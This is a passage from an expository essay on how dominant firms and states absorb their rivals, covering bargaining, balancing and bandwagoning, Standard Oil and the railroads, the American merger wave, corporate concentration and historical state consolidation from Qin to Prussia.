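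*V*(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) < *c*

where *V* is the value of the prize, 1 − *p* the rival's chance of winning and *c* its cost of war. A rival is therefore more likely to join if it is weak, if it has similar aims, or if a war would be very costly to it. When the condition fails, the leader has to guarantee the rival a share. In the example that share must be at least 2 if the two have nothing in common (*s* = 0), but only 1 if *s* is one-half. This is why compatible rivals are cheaper to absorb by agreement, quite apart from how well their staff and assets fit together.

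Compatibility in this sense depends on how far the weaker rival would approve of the leader's use of power. Rivals who want the same thing can still be incompatible. Two princes who both claim a throne have the same ambition, but neither gets much of what he wants if the other is crowned. The weaker rival also has to judge the leader's intentions in advance, and a leader that hopes to absorb it easily has a reason to profess aims it doesn't hold.

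### Balancing and bandwagoning

Weaker states can balance, by combining against the strongest state, or bandwagon, by joining it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz expected them to balance if they were free to choose, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, agreed that balancing is safer. He saw a form of the commitment problem in joining the dominant power, which "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence".

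Walt, disagreeing with Waltz, argued that states balance against threat, which depends on a state's power, how close it is, how well equipped it is to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. The most powerful state may therefore meet little resistance if it is distant or peaceable, while a weaker but more menacing state provokes a coalition. Balancing is most likely when the threatened state is strong enough to make a difference, can find allies, and does not yet know who will win. When any of these conditions is missing, bandwagoning, or joining the threatening state, becomes somewhat more likely.

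Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that this theory covers only states under threat. Other states join the stronger side because they hope to gain from it. In 1806 Napoleon won over Bavaria, Baden, Hesse-Darmstadt and Württemberg by giving them territory from smaller German states. A year later, after defeating Russia in battle, he offered the tsar new territory in return for an alliance. Mussolini sided with Germany partly because Hitler supported his plan to dominate the Mediterranean, while Britain and France did not.

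Schweller concludes from such cases that compatible political goals matter most when states choose sides. A state content with the existing order joins its defenders even when they are already the stronger side, while a dissatisfied state joins a rising challenger. Some governments also join a movement because they think it is the future, as many poorer countries did with communism during the Cold War.

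Part of this disagreement is about the definition of bandwagoning. Walt counts a state as bandwagoning only if it sides with the source of the danger, whereas Schweller also includes countries that joined the overwhelmingly stronger coalition against Iraq in 1991. Schweller's examples show that states join for gain, but he chose them to make that point, so they cannot establish that joining for gain is more common than balancing. The historian Paul Schroeder also denied that balancing was the usual response.

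Two statistical studies support the idea that weakness encourages joining. *Aliance Behavior of States in Balance of Power Theory* examined Europe and South America between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, and found that weaker states were less inclined to balance against the main threat. Carter (2022) found that weak states facing an outside threat formed alliances with aggressive neighbours, especially when they had serious political conflict at home. The political scientist Deborah Larson, whose work Schweller discusses, had suggested that shaky governments may join because they can use a powerful ally's money and prestige against domestic opponents, in which case the government may gain from joining even if the country does not.

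A weaker state can bandwagon without being absorbed. Bavaria kept its own army when it sided with Napoleon, and changed sides again before his defeat. Joining sometimes does lead to absorption, as when the southern German states entered a union with Prussia after its victories over France. A leader can also drive away allies that are still able to leave. Schweller argues that the coalition that defeated Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral states. A leader that treats its allies well will find it easier to attract others, but it loses this reason for restraint when there is nobody left to attract.

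### When the leader is too strong to oppose

*The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi, 2011) combines the two tendencies in a single sequence. A weak state becomes safer as it grows, because it can deter enemies and attract allies. Beyond some point, further growth makes it less safe, because its allies desert it and its opponents mobilise. If it still becomes so strong that no coalition could defeat it, the other states have no choice but to join it.

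The Lanchester example shows how suddenly the last change could happen. While the leader has 100, its three rivals can defeat it together and have good reason to try. As soon as one of them joins the leader, the other two can no longer win, and each may prefer to make terms before the other does. The outcome may then depend on whether the rivals trust one another enough to keep resisting together. Balancing has its own commitment problem, because each rival would rather leave the fighting to the others and has to worry that one of them is negotiating separately with the leader.

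Biology has a counterpart to balancing in which weaker competitors do not have to trust one another or agree on who will bear the burden of resisting. When a species becomes very common, any parasite or competitor that does well against it has more opportunities to spread, so the species loses some of its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It is one reason many kinds of plankton survive in much the same water instead of giving way to a single best kind. But the process takes time, and rare types must survive long enough to multiply. A dominant organisation that absorbed challengers while they were still small would leave few to grow into serious rivals.

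## How far has absorption gone in business?

Few companies have come as close to owning a whole industry as John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. Its share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 per cent to 90 per cent during the 1870s (Lamoreaux 2019, *The Problem of Bigness*). It grew mainly by buying other refiners, of which there were more than a hundred. In theory, their owners should have held out for prices that added up to more than the monopoly was worth.

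### Cleveland, 1872

Refining was then easy to enter because a refinery cost little to build, and newcomers accounted for most of the growth in output around 1870. The refiners tried to keep prices up through agreements, which Rockefeller dismissed as "ropes of sand", but somebody always broke them.

The railroads that carried the oil had the same problem, and they devised a plan to have refiners police the railroads' agreement. Selected refiners in Cleveland, Pittsburgh and other centres would form the South Improvement Company and divide their shipments among the railroads in fixed shares. In return, they would get discounts on their own freight ("rebates") and payments on the oil that their competitors shipped ("drawbacks").

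In late February 1872 freight rates rose. One Cleveland shipper's rate from the oil fields went from 35 to 65 cents a barrel without notice, according to the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, reprinted in Observatory's *The Oil War of 1872*. Oil producers protested so violently that the railroads gave up the plan within months. While the plan still looked likely to go ahead, Rockefeller persuaded most of the other Cleveland refiners to sell to him. The government later alleged that only three or four of them stayed out.

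In its purchases between 1872 and 1880, Standard nearly always made the former owners shareholders in the combined business or left them a minority stake in their old firm, and most went on managing their refineries. Even so, many of the Cleveland sellers thought the price too low. Lamoreaux, following the economists Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein, argues that only the freight scheme can explain why they accepted it. A firm outside a price-fixing group can normally undercut the members and prosper, but these firms expected to pay more for transport than Standard did, and expected part of what they paid to go to Standard.

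On 25 March the railroads promised equal rates for all shippers. Standard still received a rebate of 25 cents a barrel from April to mid-November, as one of its executives testified (cited by Tarbell in Observatory's *Laying the Foundations of a Trust*). Standard then merged secretly with refiners in other cities who had joined the scheme. It now shipped enough oil to insist on further rebates, and it used this advantage to buy most of the remaining independents.

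### Purchase or price war?

McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, argued that Standard would have been foolish to ruin its rivals by selling below cost, as the popular story says it did. A firm with 75 per cent of a market sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so if their costs are equal it also loses three times as much in a price war. The rivals can shut down until the price recovers, and if they go bankrupt, somebody else can buy their plants and start again. If the firm buys its rivals instead, it begins to earn monopoly profits at once.

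McGee then searched more than 11,000 pages of testimony and exhibits from the government's lawsuit against Standard for evidence about every refinery the company was known to have bought. He concluded that Standard had not used predatory pricing against refiners. Among retailers and wholesalers, he found fewer than ten small dealers whose sale or disappearance might have been connected to local price cuts. Several people who testified to Standard's ruthlessness had left the company and started successful competitors. One dealer, Mr Joseph, sold his business to Standard and promised to stay out of oil, then built another depot, cut prices and sold to Standard again.

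McGee left the railroad rebates out of his inquiry, though, so his evidence that Standard bought its rivals does not show that they were free to refuse. Granitz and Klein (1996) made the rebates central in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*. They argue that the monopoly was in transport, where entry was difficult. Standard moved its shipments between railroads to keep each at its agreed share of the traffic. The railroads, in turn, charged other refiners high rates, which helped Standard buy those refiners and kept new ones out. In their account, Standard lost its power over prices whenever the railroads' agreement broke down.

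Other scholars dispute this. Some historians see the rebates as payment for savings that Standard's business brought the railroads. Standard had received a discount on its own oil since 1868, as Crane notes in *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, and those savings could explain it. A payment on a competitor's oil is much harder to explain this way. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* rejects both the predatory-pricing story and the story about the South Improvement Company, a scheme it attributes to the president of the Pennsylvania Railroad. But Rockefeller could profit from the threat no matter who had thought of it. On balance, the evidence suggests that Standard gained its monopoly by buying competitors, and that its advantage in freight kept the purchase prices low.

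### Railroads and the panic of 1893

The railroads themselves consolidated twenty years later, after many of them had failed. A railroad's costs are mostly fixed, and running an empty train costs nearly as much as running a full one, so lines that competed for traffic cut their rates to ruinous levels. Builders had also laid about 71,000 miles of track in the 1880s, more than some regions needed. After the financial panic of 1893, nearly 200 railroads with 41,000 miles of track went into receivership, according to the encyclopedia article *The Railroads*.

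One ambitious attempt at absorption helped to start the panic of 1893. In February 1892 the Reading Railroad leased two competitors for 999 years, which gave it between 50 and 60 per cent of the anthracite coal that heated the cities of the north-east. A New Jersey court cancelled one of the leases that August. The Reading's president then borrowed money to buy into New England railroads, which made him a competitor of J. P. Morgan, his most important financier. The company collapsed a year after the leases, and Brunk, in *The Reading Railroad 1892-1893*, argues that its collapse set off the panic.

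Ending competition between railroads required bringing them under common control, because bankruptcy did not remove competitors. As Dobbin (1995) explains in *Railroads*, a bankrupt line usually kept running because nobody could put its track to another use. New owners often bought it for a fraction of what it had cost to build. Free of the old debts, they could charge less than solvent lines nearby, some of which then failed too.

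Morgan did this for several large systems. He acquired bankrupt lines, gave them enough new capital to survive, cut their costs and arranged agreements with competing lines. He then usually put each company under a trust of investors for some years to make sure it kept to the agreements. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's 228,000 miles of track and 85 per cent of railroad earnings, according to the University of Groningen's *Consolidations*. A financier had assembled some of these groups, so the absorber was not always the strongest railroad. No single group took over the rest, although several each dominated a region.

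### How a ban on cartels led to mergers

Before they merged, the railroads tried cartels, in which independent firms agree on prices or divide up the traffic. These worked for a while. In Massachusetts 41 railroads failed between 1870 and 1875, but only ten in the next five years, when a cartel covered the main routes. But the courts would not enforce the agreements, and the most important one had broken down by 1884. Congress banned the pooling of railroad traffic in 1887, and in 1890 it passed the Sherman Act against restraints of trade. Neither law had much effect on the railroads until the Supreme Court upheld both in 1897. Competing railroads could no longer agree on prices, but they could still merge. Railroad mergers rose from between 30 and 40 a year in the mid-1890s to nearly 130 in 1900.

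The ban on cartels did not by itself lead firms to merge. Dobbin and Dowd (2000), in *The market that antitrust built*, studied 167 railroad acquisitions and described two competing ways of doing business without cartels. Some railroads wanted to destroy their rivals, but financiers preferred friendly mergers and threatened to withhold capital from any railroad that tried.

*Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* (Bittlingmayer, 1984) extended the argument to manufacturing. Suppose a cartel holds together half the time, so its members get half of what a monopoly would gain. A merger would get them the whole gain, but a single large company may cost more to run. If the extra cost is more than half the gain, the firms do better with the cartel. If the law then forbids cartels, a merger becomes worthwhile at any extra cost smaller than the whole gain. Many manufacturers had fixed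 prices together before they merged. The Supreme Court made its first crucial rulings against price-fixing between 1897 and 1899, but did not rule against a merger of competitors until 1904.

The timing fits, but American law can't fully explain the merger wave, because mergers also surged in most other industrial countries, as Smythe points out in *The Supreme Court and the Trusts*. Lamoreaux puts more weight on economic conditions. In a summary of her book *The Great Merger Movement*, she explains that manufacturers had built expensive mass-production plants during years of fast growth, then fought fierce price wars in the depression that began in 1893. Britain's railways are some evidence for the legal explanation. Parliament let them enforce their cartels, and concentration hardly changed between 1870 and 1921. But Parliament also rejected proposed mergers, so the comparison can't separate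 the effects of the two policies.

### The great merger wave

Mergers transformed American manufacturing between 1895 and 1904. Promoters formed four large combinations in 1895, 16 in 1898 and 63 in 1899, but only three in 1904, according to Lamoreaux's *Introduction* (1985). About 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations. Lamoreaux conservatively estimates that about half of these combinations began with more than 40 per cent of their market, and about a third with more than 70 per cent. In *Factories of Ideas?*, Creanza (2025) counts more than 2,600 merging firms, an average of 9.8 per combination.

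The merger wave is weaker evidence than it seems that leaders absorb their rivals, because the typical deal combined many or all of the competitors in an industry at once, and there need not have been a leader among them. One would expect such broad mergers from the merger paradox, since a merger that leaves out several competitors can lose money.

The combinations also failed to hold on to what they had gained. Their price increases attracted new firms, and most combinations quickly lost market share. The new firms were also usually more efficient, according to the abstract of Lamoreaux's *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904*. The exceptions were combinations that could keep newcomers out. US Steel controlled so much iron ore that it led its industry for decades. Yet even its share of the American market fell from two-thirds when it was formed in 1901 to one-third by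 the 1930s, as McCraw and Reinhardt report in *Losing to Win*.

A dominant firm may choose to let its market share shrink. It can keep its price high and let competitors in slowly, if the profits in the meantime are worth more than the customers it loses. *The Decline of Dominant Firms, 1905–1929* (Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat, 1984) found that the record of 42 once-dominant American manufacturers largely fits this explanation. In the paper's model, firms that are harder to compete with earn more and lose share more slowly. The owners of such a firm may do well, but the firm does not end up with the whole market.

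### A century of rising concentration

Although many of the early giants lost ground, large firms as a group became more important. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) estimated how much the largest 1 per cent of US corporations held, using statistics that the US tax authority has published since 1918. These give the number of corporations in each size band and their combined assets, sales or income. The top 1 per cent's share of all corporate assets rose from 70 per cent in 1931 to 97 per cent in 2018, and their share of sales rose from 60 per cent in 1959 to 80 per cent in 2018. The largest 0.1 per cent held 47 per cent of assets in the early 1930s and 88 per cent by 2018.

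| Sector | Asset share of the largest 1%, 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Construction | 42% | 43% | 63% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

The United States had about 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1 per cent grew from about 4,600 firms to about 58,000. If thousands of tiny companies register, the top 1 per cent includes more firms and its share rises, even if no large firm has grown. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by measuring the top 1 per cent as a share of the top 10 per cent, which tiny companies should hardly affect, and found the same rise. The trend is weaker among the very largest firms. *Some Facts about Dominant Firms*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds that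 the dominant American firms have not become larger since 1960.

Economists also disagree about whether rising national concentration means that customers have less choice. Suppose ten equal towns have one shop each, all separately owned. Each shop has 10 per cent of national sales, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1,000 nationally but 10,000 in each town. A chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the trade. The national index rises to 2,750, while the index in each town falls to 5,000. Customers have more choice, even though national concentration has risen. If the chain had bought the ten shops instead, the national index would have risen to 10,000 and customers would have had no more choice than before.

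Kwon and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that something like the first case has happened, with concentration falling in particular places or products as large firms expand into more markets. They make no claim about market power themselves, and they find no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales. Their data also don't distinguish firms that grew by buying others from firms that grew by expanding their own operations, so the century-long rise in concentration could reflect a lot of absorption or fairly little.

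### Buying a rival to end its project

Some purchases remove a competitor without putting its assets to use. Standard Oil bought 123 refineries and dismantled at least 75 of them, though it kept many of the people who had run them. McGee thought these people might matter more than the plants, because a skilled manager who left could start another refinery.

In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for drug companies that bought a rival's project to stop it. They compared acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's existing products to those that did not. Buyers were less likely to continue developing the overlapping drugs, especially when they faced little competition or when their own patents had a long time to run. Overlap should have made no difference if buyers dropped only drugs that had failed in testing. Buyers might also drop projects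 that duplicate their own work, but that would not explain why weak competition made a difference. The researchers estimated that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample were made to stop a rival's project.

These deals destroy a rival's project instead of absorbing it, and on this estimate they are a small minority even in an industry where a single patent can be extremely valuable. The great merger wave, by contrast, seems to have encouraged research. Creanza compared merged firms with similar firms that stayed separate, and added together the earlier patents of each combination's members so that size alone would not produce a difference. Combinations whose members already held patents then obtained about six more a year, roughly four times their previous rate. Much of the gain came from the research laboratories that many of them set up. Creanza estimates that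 the wave increased the number of breakthrough patents by 30 per cent in fields close to science, such as chemistry and electronics, but reduced it by nearly 7 per cent in others.

### Break-ups, bad mergers and new technology

In 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to leave the trust through which it controlled its acquisitions. Standard complied, then kept its monopoly by moving to New Jersey, where the law let one company hold shares in another. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ended the monopoly by breaking up Standard, and it also broke up the American Tobacco Company. By then Standard already had several large competitors. Its share of refining had probably fallen to about 75 per cent as early as 1888, though McGee warns that the figures are unreliable.

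Other combinations failed without court intervention. In 1968 the Pennsylvania and New York Central railroads, long-time rivals, merged to form Penn Central because neither could survive alone. Within two years the new company was losing money so fast that the federal government had to step in, and by 1976 a public corporation, Conrail, had taken over its freight business.

Penn Central had absorbed its main railroad competitor when the more serious competition came from roads. American railroads carried almost all passengers between cities before 1920, but only 6 per cent by 1950, when private cars carried 86 per cent. The railroads' share of freight fell from 69 per cent in 1945 to 40 per cent in 1970. Buying every other railroad in the country would not have stopped this. Kerosene sellers in Cleveland also faced competition from a different product, natural gas. In 1902 the city had 115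 kerosene peddlers and no natural-gas meters, according to a Standard Oil witness. Six years later it had 40 peddlers and almost 84,000 meters.

A leader can also lose to a competitor that makes the same product differently. Ford dominated the American car industry with a single cheap model until General Motors offered buyers more variety. Kay and Hannah (1998), in *Myth of critical mass*, add that General Motors did not extend its dominance when the car market became global, because smaller firms could now sell abroad too. Faccio and McConnell find that the main obstacles to displacing a leader are its initial size and its political connections, which help most where regulations restrict entry.

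No private firm in these American industries absorbed the whole market and kept it. Standard Oil came closest, but its position depended on railroads it did not own. US Steel lasted longer than most because its competitors could not easily find other ore. Both had a hold on something that newcomers needed and could not reproduce, whereas a combination that owned only factories soon faced competition from new factories. Railways did come under a single owner in France in 1937 and Britain in 1947, but that owner was the state.

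## How far has absorption gone among states?

States have been absorbing one another for far longer than firms have. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, in *From Autonomous Villages to the State* (2005), estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units in 1500 BC, most of them single villages. It now has 193. Carneiro thought this trend pointed to the political unification of the world. In 1978 he projected a single state by about 2300, but his later estimate was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

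### Counting states that left no records

All figures for 1500 BC are rough reconstructions, because nobody counted the villages at the time. The political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997) explained his own estimates in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*. He assumed that before the first states, groups of about ten people each controlled some 100 square kilometres, an area one can cross on foot in two hours. The world's land outside Antarctica has room for 1.3 million such groups. If people lived in bands of a hundred instead, which he thought less likely, there would have been about a tenth as many groups.

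For later periods, Taagepera measured the areas of states on maps in historical atlases. A simple count would give Monaco as much weight as Russia, so he used an "effective number", which is 10,000 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A market that scores 3,000 on the index has an effective number of 3.3, so it is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal firms.

| Period | Effective number of states, by area |
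|---|---|
| Before the first states | Up to about 1 million |
| 3000 to 650 BC | Never below 8,000 |
| 500 BC to AD 1600 | Between about 1,300 and 30 |
| 1925 | 9 |
| 1990 | 19 |
| 1995 | 24 |

The sharpest fall came around 600 BC. Taagepera credits the new skill of giving provincial governors real power without letting them become independent princes. Persia managed this partly by using relay stations to carry messages faster. The low of 1925 came when the British Empire was at its largest.

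A 1997 curve in which the effective number of states halves about every 365 years fits these data well, and would reach a single state around the year 3800. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) updates the date to about 3700 by area and 5000 by population, or 4600 when combined with the record of the largest states. But the actual numbers have differed from the 1997 curve by as much as a factor of ten. The curve gives about 29 for 1995, so anywhere from three to nearly 300 equal states would have been within the usual range.

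The trend also looks different when measured by population instead of area. The effective number of states had already fallen to about 5 by AD 100, mainly because China held so many of the world's people. It was about 5 again in the nineteenth century and 15 in 1995, so there has been no clear movement towards fewer states by this measure for 1,900 years. Much of the apparent trend by area came from states claiming steppe, desert and tundra where hardly anyone lived. Taagepera points out that no such land is left to claim, so any future state of record size would have to take territory from other states.

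No single state kept growing throughout. Among 78 large states that had risen and fallen, the median state spent only 130 years above half its greatest size, and this did not change over five millennia. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, a 2021 review, reports that societies have often shrunk and lost complexity, though growth has been more common. The anthropologist Raoul Naroll expected a world state much sooner than Taagepera did. In 1967 he assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

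### Why villages joined at all

After living with the Kuikuru of central Brazil, Carneiro doubted the view, common among archaeologists when he began his fieldwork in the 1950s, that states arose more or less automatically once farmers could grow a surplus. The Kuikuru farmed more productively than the Inca but lived in a single independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca ruled some ten million.

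Villages fought wars in both the Amazon forest and coastal Peru, but the losers had different options. In the Amazon forest, a defeated village could move away and clear new fields. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys between desert, mountains and sea. Once the good land was full, a defeated village had to stay and submit, so victors accumulated subjects. Carneiro (1970), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, generalised this into a theory he called circumscription. The Nile valley, Crete and the basin of Mexico fit it well. Along the Amazon River itself, where fish and fertile mud attracted dense settlement, neighbouring villages could also stop a defeated village from moving away.

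Conquest did not guarantee lasting control. A victorious chief usually left the defeated chiefs in office for convenience, and they looked for a chance to break away. In the sixteenth century, a chiefdom subject to Coosa, in what is now Georgia, stopped paying tribute, and Coosa asked Spanish soldiers to help bring it back under control. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, had instead replaced the lesser chiefs with his own brothers and sons.

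Critics have found cases that don't fit Carneiro's theory. *Carneiro's Social Circumscription Theory* points to states in Uganda, where neither geography nor crowded neighbours hemmed people in. *Early State Formation* objects that the mountains around the basin of Mexico were no barrier to people who walked everywhere. According to *Political Integration without Warfare* (2012), Carneiro was right that government over several communities usually began with conquest or the threat of it, but wrong to assume constant warfare between independent communities. Some communities also united because a stronger neighbour was about to attack them. This was balancing, but it ended their independence just as conquest would have.

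Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, used a computer simulation to test the role of war. They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide, and each square of farmland began as an independent society. In the simulation, societies attack their neighbours, and they win more often if they are large and have institutions that help big groups cooperate. Mountains make defence easier. These institutions are hard to maintain, so societies tend to lose them over time, and large societies without them fall apart. But a victor may impose its institutions on the loser. This happens more often where war is intense, and war intensifies as chariots and cavalry spread from the Eurasian steppe.

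The researchers ran the simulation for the period from 1500 BC to AD 1500 and compared the results with a map of where large states had existed. It accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in the historical data, but only 16 per cent when the spread of military technology was left out. This is good evidence that war helped to build large states near the steppe, but not that the process leads to a single state, because large societies in the simulation keep breaking up. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett, 2022) describes a later simulation that could match the record only when it included particular regional advances in warfare and farming at particular times. If those advances happened by chance, then chance also determined much of where large states arose.

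### Is a world state inevitable?

Military technology is also central to *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003). Wendt argues that rival states must keep improving their weapons or risk defeat, so war becomes more destructive until even a large state cannot protect its people on its own. He concedes that this would not be enough to produce a world state, because nuclear deterrence may let states live with a stand-off, and each would want the others to disarm first.

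Wendt therefore adds a second force, the desire of people and groups to have others recognise them as having rights. They will fight and die for this recognition. As long as a state can kill outsiders without answering to anybody, some people will lack it and the system will be unstable. Wendt thinks the system can become stable only when a common authority controls the use of organised force. National armies and local self-government could survive under that authority, and he says the European Union would qualify as one if it were completed and extended to the whole world.

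Wendt guesses that a world state will take 100 to 200 years to form, but he says his argument doesn't depend on the date, and he allows for setbacks, so it is hard to see what could happen in the next century that would prove him wrong. As evidence, he cites Carneiro's estimate that there were 600,000 independent communities in 1000 BC. There are now about 200, but the decline could stop there. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little in human affairs is beyond human choice. Even if Wendt is right, his world state would be a singleton that arose through mutual recognition, so it need not involve a leader absorbing its rivals.

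### China united, Europe divided

Qin, a kingdom in the west of what is now China, absorbed every major rival in its region, conquering the last of the six in 221 BC. For centuries before that, ancient China had looked much like early modern Europe. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* describes how Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each rose in turn but failed to dominate the others, because rivals combined against them or they overreached.

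Qin was one of the weaker powers until 356 BC, when it began to reform. It gave land to every registered man, taxed away almost everything above subsistence, conscripted the whole male population, and extended its administration to individual households. In the three centuries before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51.

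An alliance responded to these attacks only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three defeated Qin but did not stop its rise. The six rivals were busy fighting one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and for a long time it was not obvious that Qin was the most dangerous state. When they did combine, Qin used lies and bribes to divide them. In 312 BC it promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he abandoned his alliance with Qi, but after he did so he received only six. In 247 BC, after an allied army had defeated Qin, Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the allied commander wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed the commander, and the alliance dissolved.

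European rulers who wanted to dominate their neighbours had similar ambitions but weaker governments. They tended to hire mercenaries, borrow from bankers and sell public offices, which raised armies quickly but left the state poorer and less able to control them. Hui calls these "self-weakening expedients". If she is right, Europe stayed divided partly because its would-be conquerors were bad at mobilising their own countries, and the balance of power mattered less than is usually thought.

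The Qin dynasty fell within fifteen years of unifying China. The Han dynasty reunited the empire, and later dynasties did so again after each collapse, but nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire in western Europe. The historian Walter Scheidel examines this contrast in *Escape from Rome* (2019). He estimates that Rome at its height ruled about four in five Europeans, and that no later power ruled much more than one in five for long. Scheidel emphasises distance from the steppe as a cause. Northern China faced mounted raiders whom only a large state could fight, while most of western Europe did not.

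In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama, Youhong Lin and Tuan-Hwee Sng tested another geographical explanation, popularised by Jared Diamond, that mountains and seas divide Europe while China has few such barriers. Their simulation divides the map into small hexagons that each begin as an independent state. Wars break out more often over productive land, rough terrain makes conquest harder, and conquered places sometimes secede. China usually ended up under one state and Europe under several. Mountains and seas were enough to produce this result, but it also appeared when the researchers left out terrain and kept only differences in farmland, because northern China has one large fertile core and Europe has several smaller ones.

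Geography can explain why unifiers kept succeeding in China over two thousand years, but not why Qin succeeded in 221 BC when five others had failed on the same land. Explaining that requires an account like Hui's, in which better reforms or a more stubborn alliance could have changed who won or when.

### How often did balancing work?

China might be an exception, and political scientists long treated it as one. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) checked this in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* by studying balancing in eight cases that together span more than 2,000 years, including the Assyrian Empire, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, and the Aztecs and Incas. They concluded that the record contradicts any theory in which systems of states tend towards balance. The companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman,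 Little and Wohlforth, 2007), reports that balance and dominance have been about equally common.

Threatened states often tried to balance against a rising power, but they failed for reasons such as leaving the fighting to others or recognising the danger too late. More often, rising powers stopped because they could not govern what they had conquered, or because a new competitor appeared from outside the region. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), which summarises an essay on four books about the subject, likewise concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory, though a weak version might survive.

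These findings are about dominance, which need not involve absorption. China was by far the strongest power in East Asia for most of the period from 1300 to 1900, yet Korea, Vietnam and Japan kept their own governments for nearly all of it. The sample is also small, with only eight cases, and it includes several of the most famous empires in history. Still, the cases show that balancing does not reliably stop a leader. Early modern Europe, on which scholars based the theory, may have been unusually favourable to balancing.

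### What Rome gave its allies

Rome at first ruled much of Italy indirectly. After it defeated a revolt of its Latin neighbours in 338 BC, it gave some communities full citizenship and others citizenship without a vote. Over the next seventy years, it bound most of the rest of the peninsula by separate treaties. These allies kept their own governments and paid no regular tax, but they had to supply soldiers, who got a share of the plunder and sometimes of the conquered land. The historian Tim Cornell compared the system to a gang that compensates its victims by enrolling them and letting them share in the next robbery.

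This made Rome very hard to defeat. The Greek historian Polybius estimated that Rome could call on about 770,000 men in 225 BC, of whom only 273,000 were Romans or their closest partners, the Campanians. His totals may be too high, but the proportions suggest that nearly two-thirds came from other allies. When the Carthaginian general Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, he expected the allies to desert. Capua and much of the south did, but the Latins and most of central Italy stayed. Rome could therefore raise new armies faster than Hannibal could destroy them.

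The allies still had no say in Roman policy, although by the second century BC they were doing much of the fighting for Rome's empire. In 91 BC many of them revolted. Rome won the war only after offering citizenship, first to the communities that had stayed loyal and then to rebels who laid down their arms. The census recorded about 394,000 citizens in 115 BC and 910,000 in 70 BC. Most ancient writers say the rebels had wanted citizenship all along. Henrik Mouritsen argues in *Italian Unification* (1998) that many had fought for independence, and that later Romans simplified the story. Either way, the allies gained equal rights by showing that they could still do Rome serious harm.

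### What Prussia gave the German states

In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria and the German states that had sided with Austria, but it treated these rivals very unequally. It annexed Hanover, whose territory lay between Prussia's eastern and western provinces, deposed the king and seized his fortune. Saxony had also fought on Austria's side, but it kept its king and its own administration and joined a new federation led by Prussia.

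Bavaria had also sided with Austria, but it was larger and further away, and Prussia left it independent. It joined in November 1870, while Prussia and the southern states were fighting France together, and it got the best terms of all. It kept its own railways, post office and beer tax, and its king commanded the Bavarian army in peacetime. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, also secretly paid the Bavarian king around the time the Bavarian king formally proposed that Prussia's ruler become emperor. The money came from the fortune Bismarck had taken from the king of Hanover.

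The German Empire's constitution gave the smaller kingdoms some protection. Prussia had about three-fifths of the empire's population but only 17 of the 58 votes in the Federal Council, where the states were represented. Fourteen votes could block a constitutional amendment, and Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg together had exactly that many. But Prussia could also block amendments alone, and its king commanded the armed forces in war and appointed the chancellor.

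Prussia did not annex all the other German states when it united Germany, as the kingdom of Piedmont had done with the Italian states a few years earlier. The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt argues in *Structuring the State* (2006) that it didn't have to. The German states had working parliaments and could collect taxes and keep order, so Prussia could leave these tasks to them. Most of the Italian states could not be trusted with them, so Piedmont took them over. On this account, a well-run rival can join on better terms because its government is worth keeping.

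Carneiro said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. The German case partly supports him. Bavaria's parliament voted to join the German union, but Bavaria had lost a war to Prussia four years earlier and had little prospect of surviving alone. It kept special rights within the union until 1919, when a new republican constitution abolished most of them. The union has outlived Prussia, the state that created it, which the victors of the Second World War formally abolished in 1947.

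### Why there are more states than in 1945

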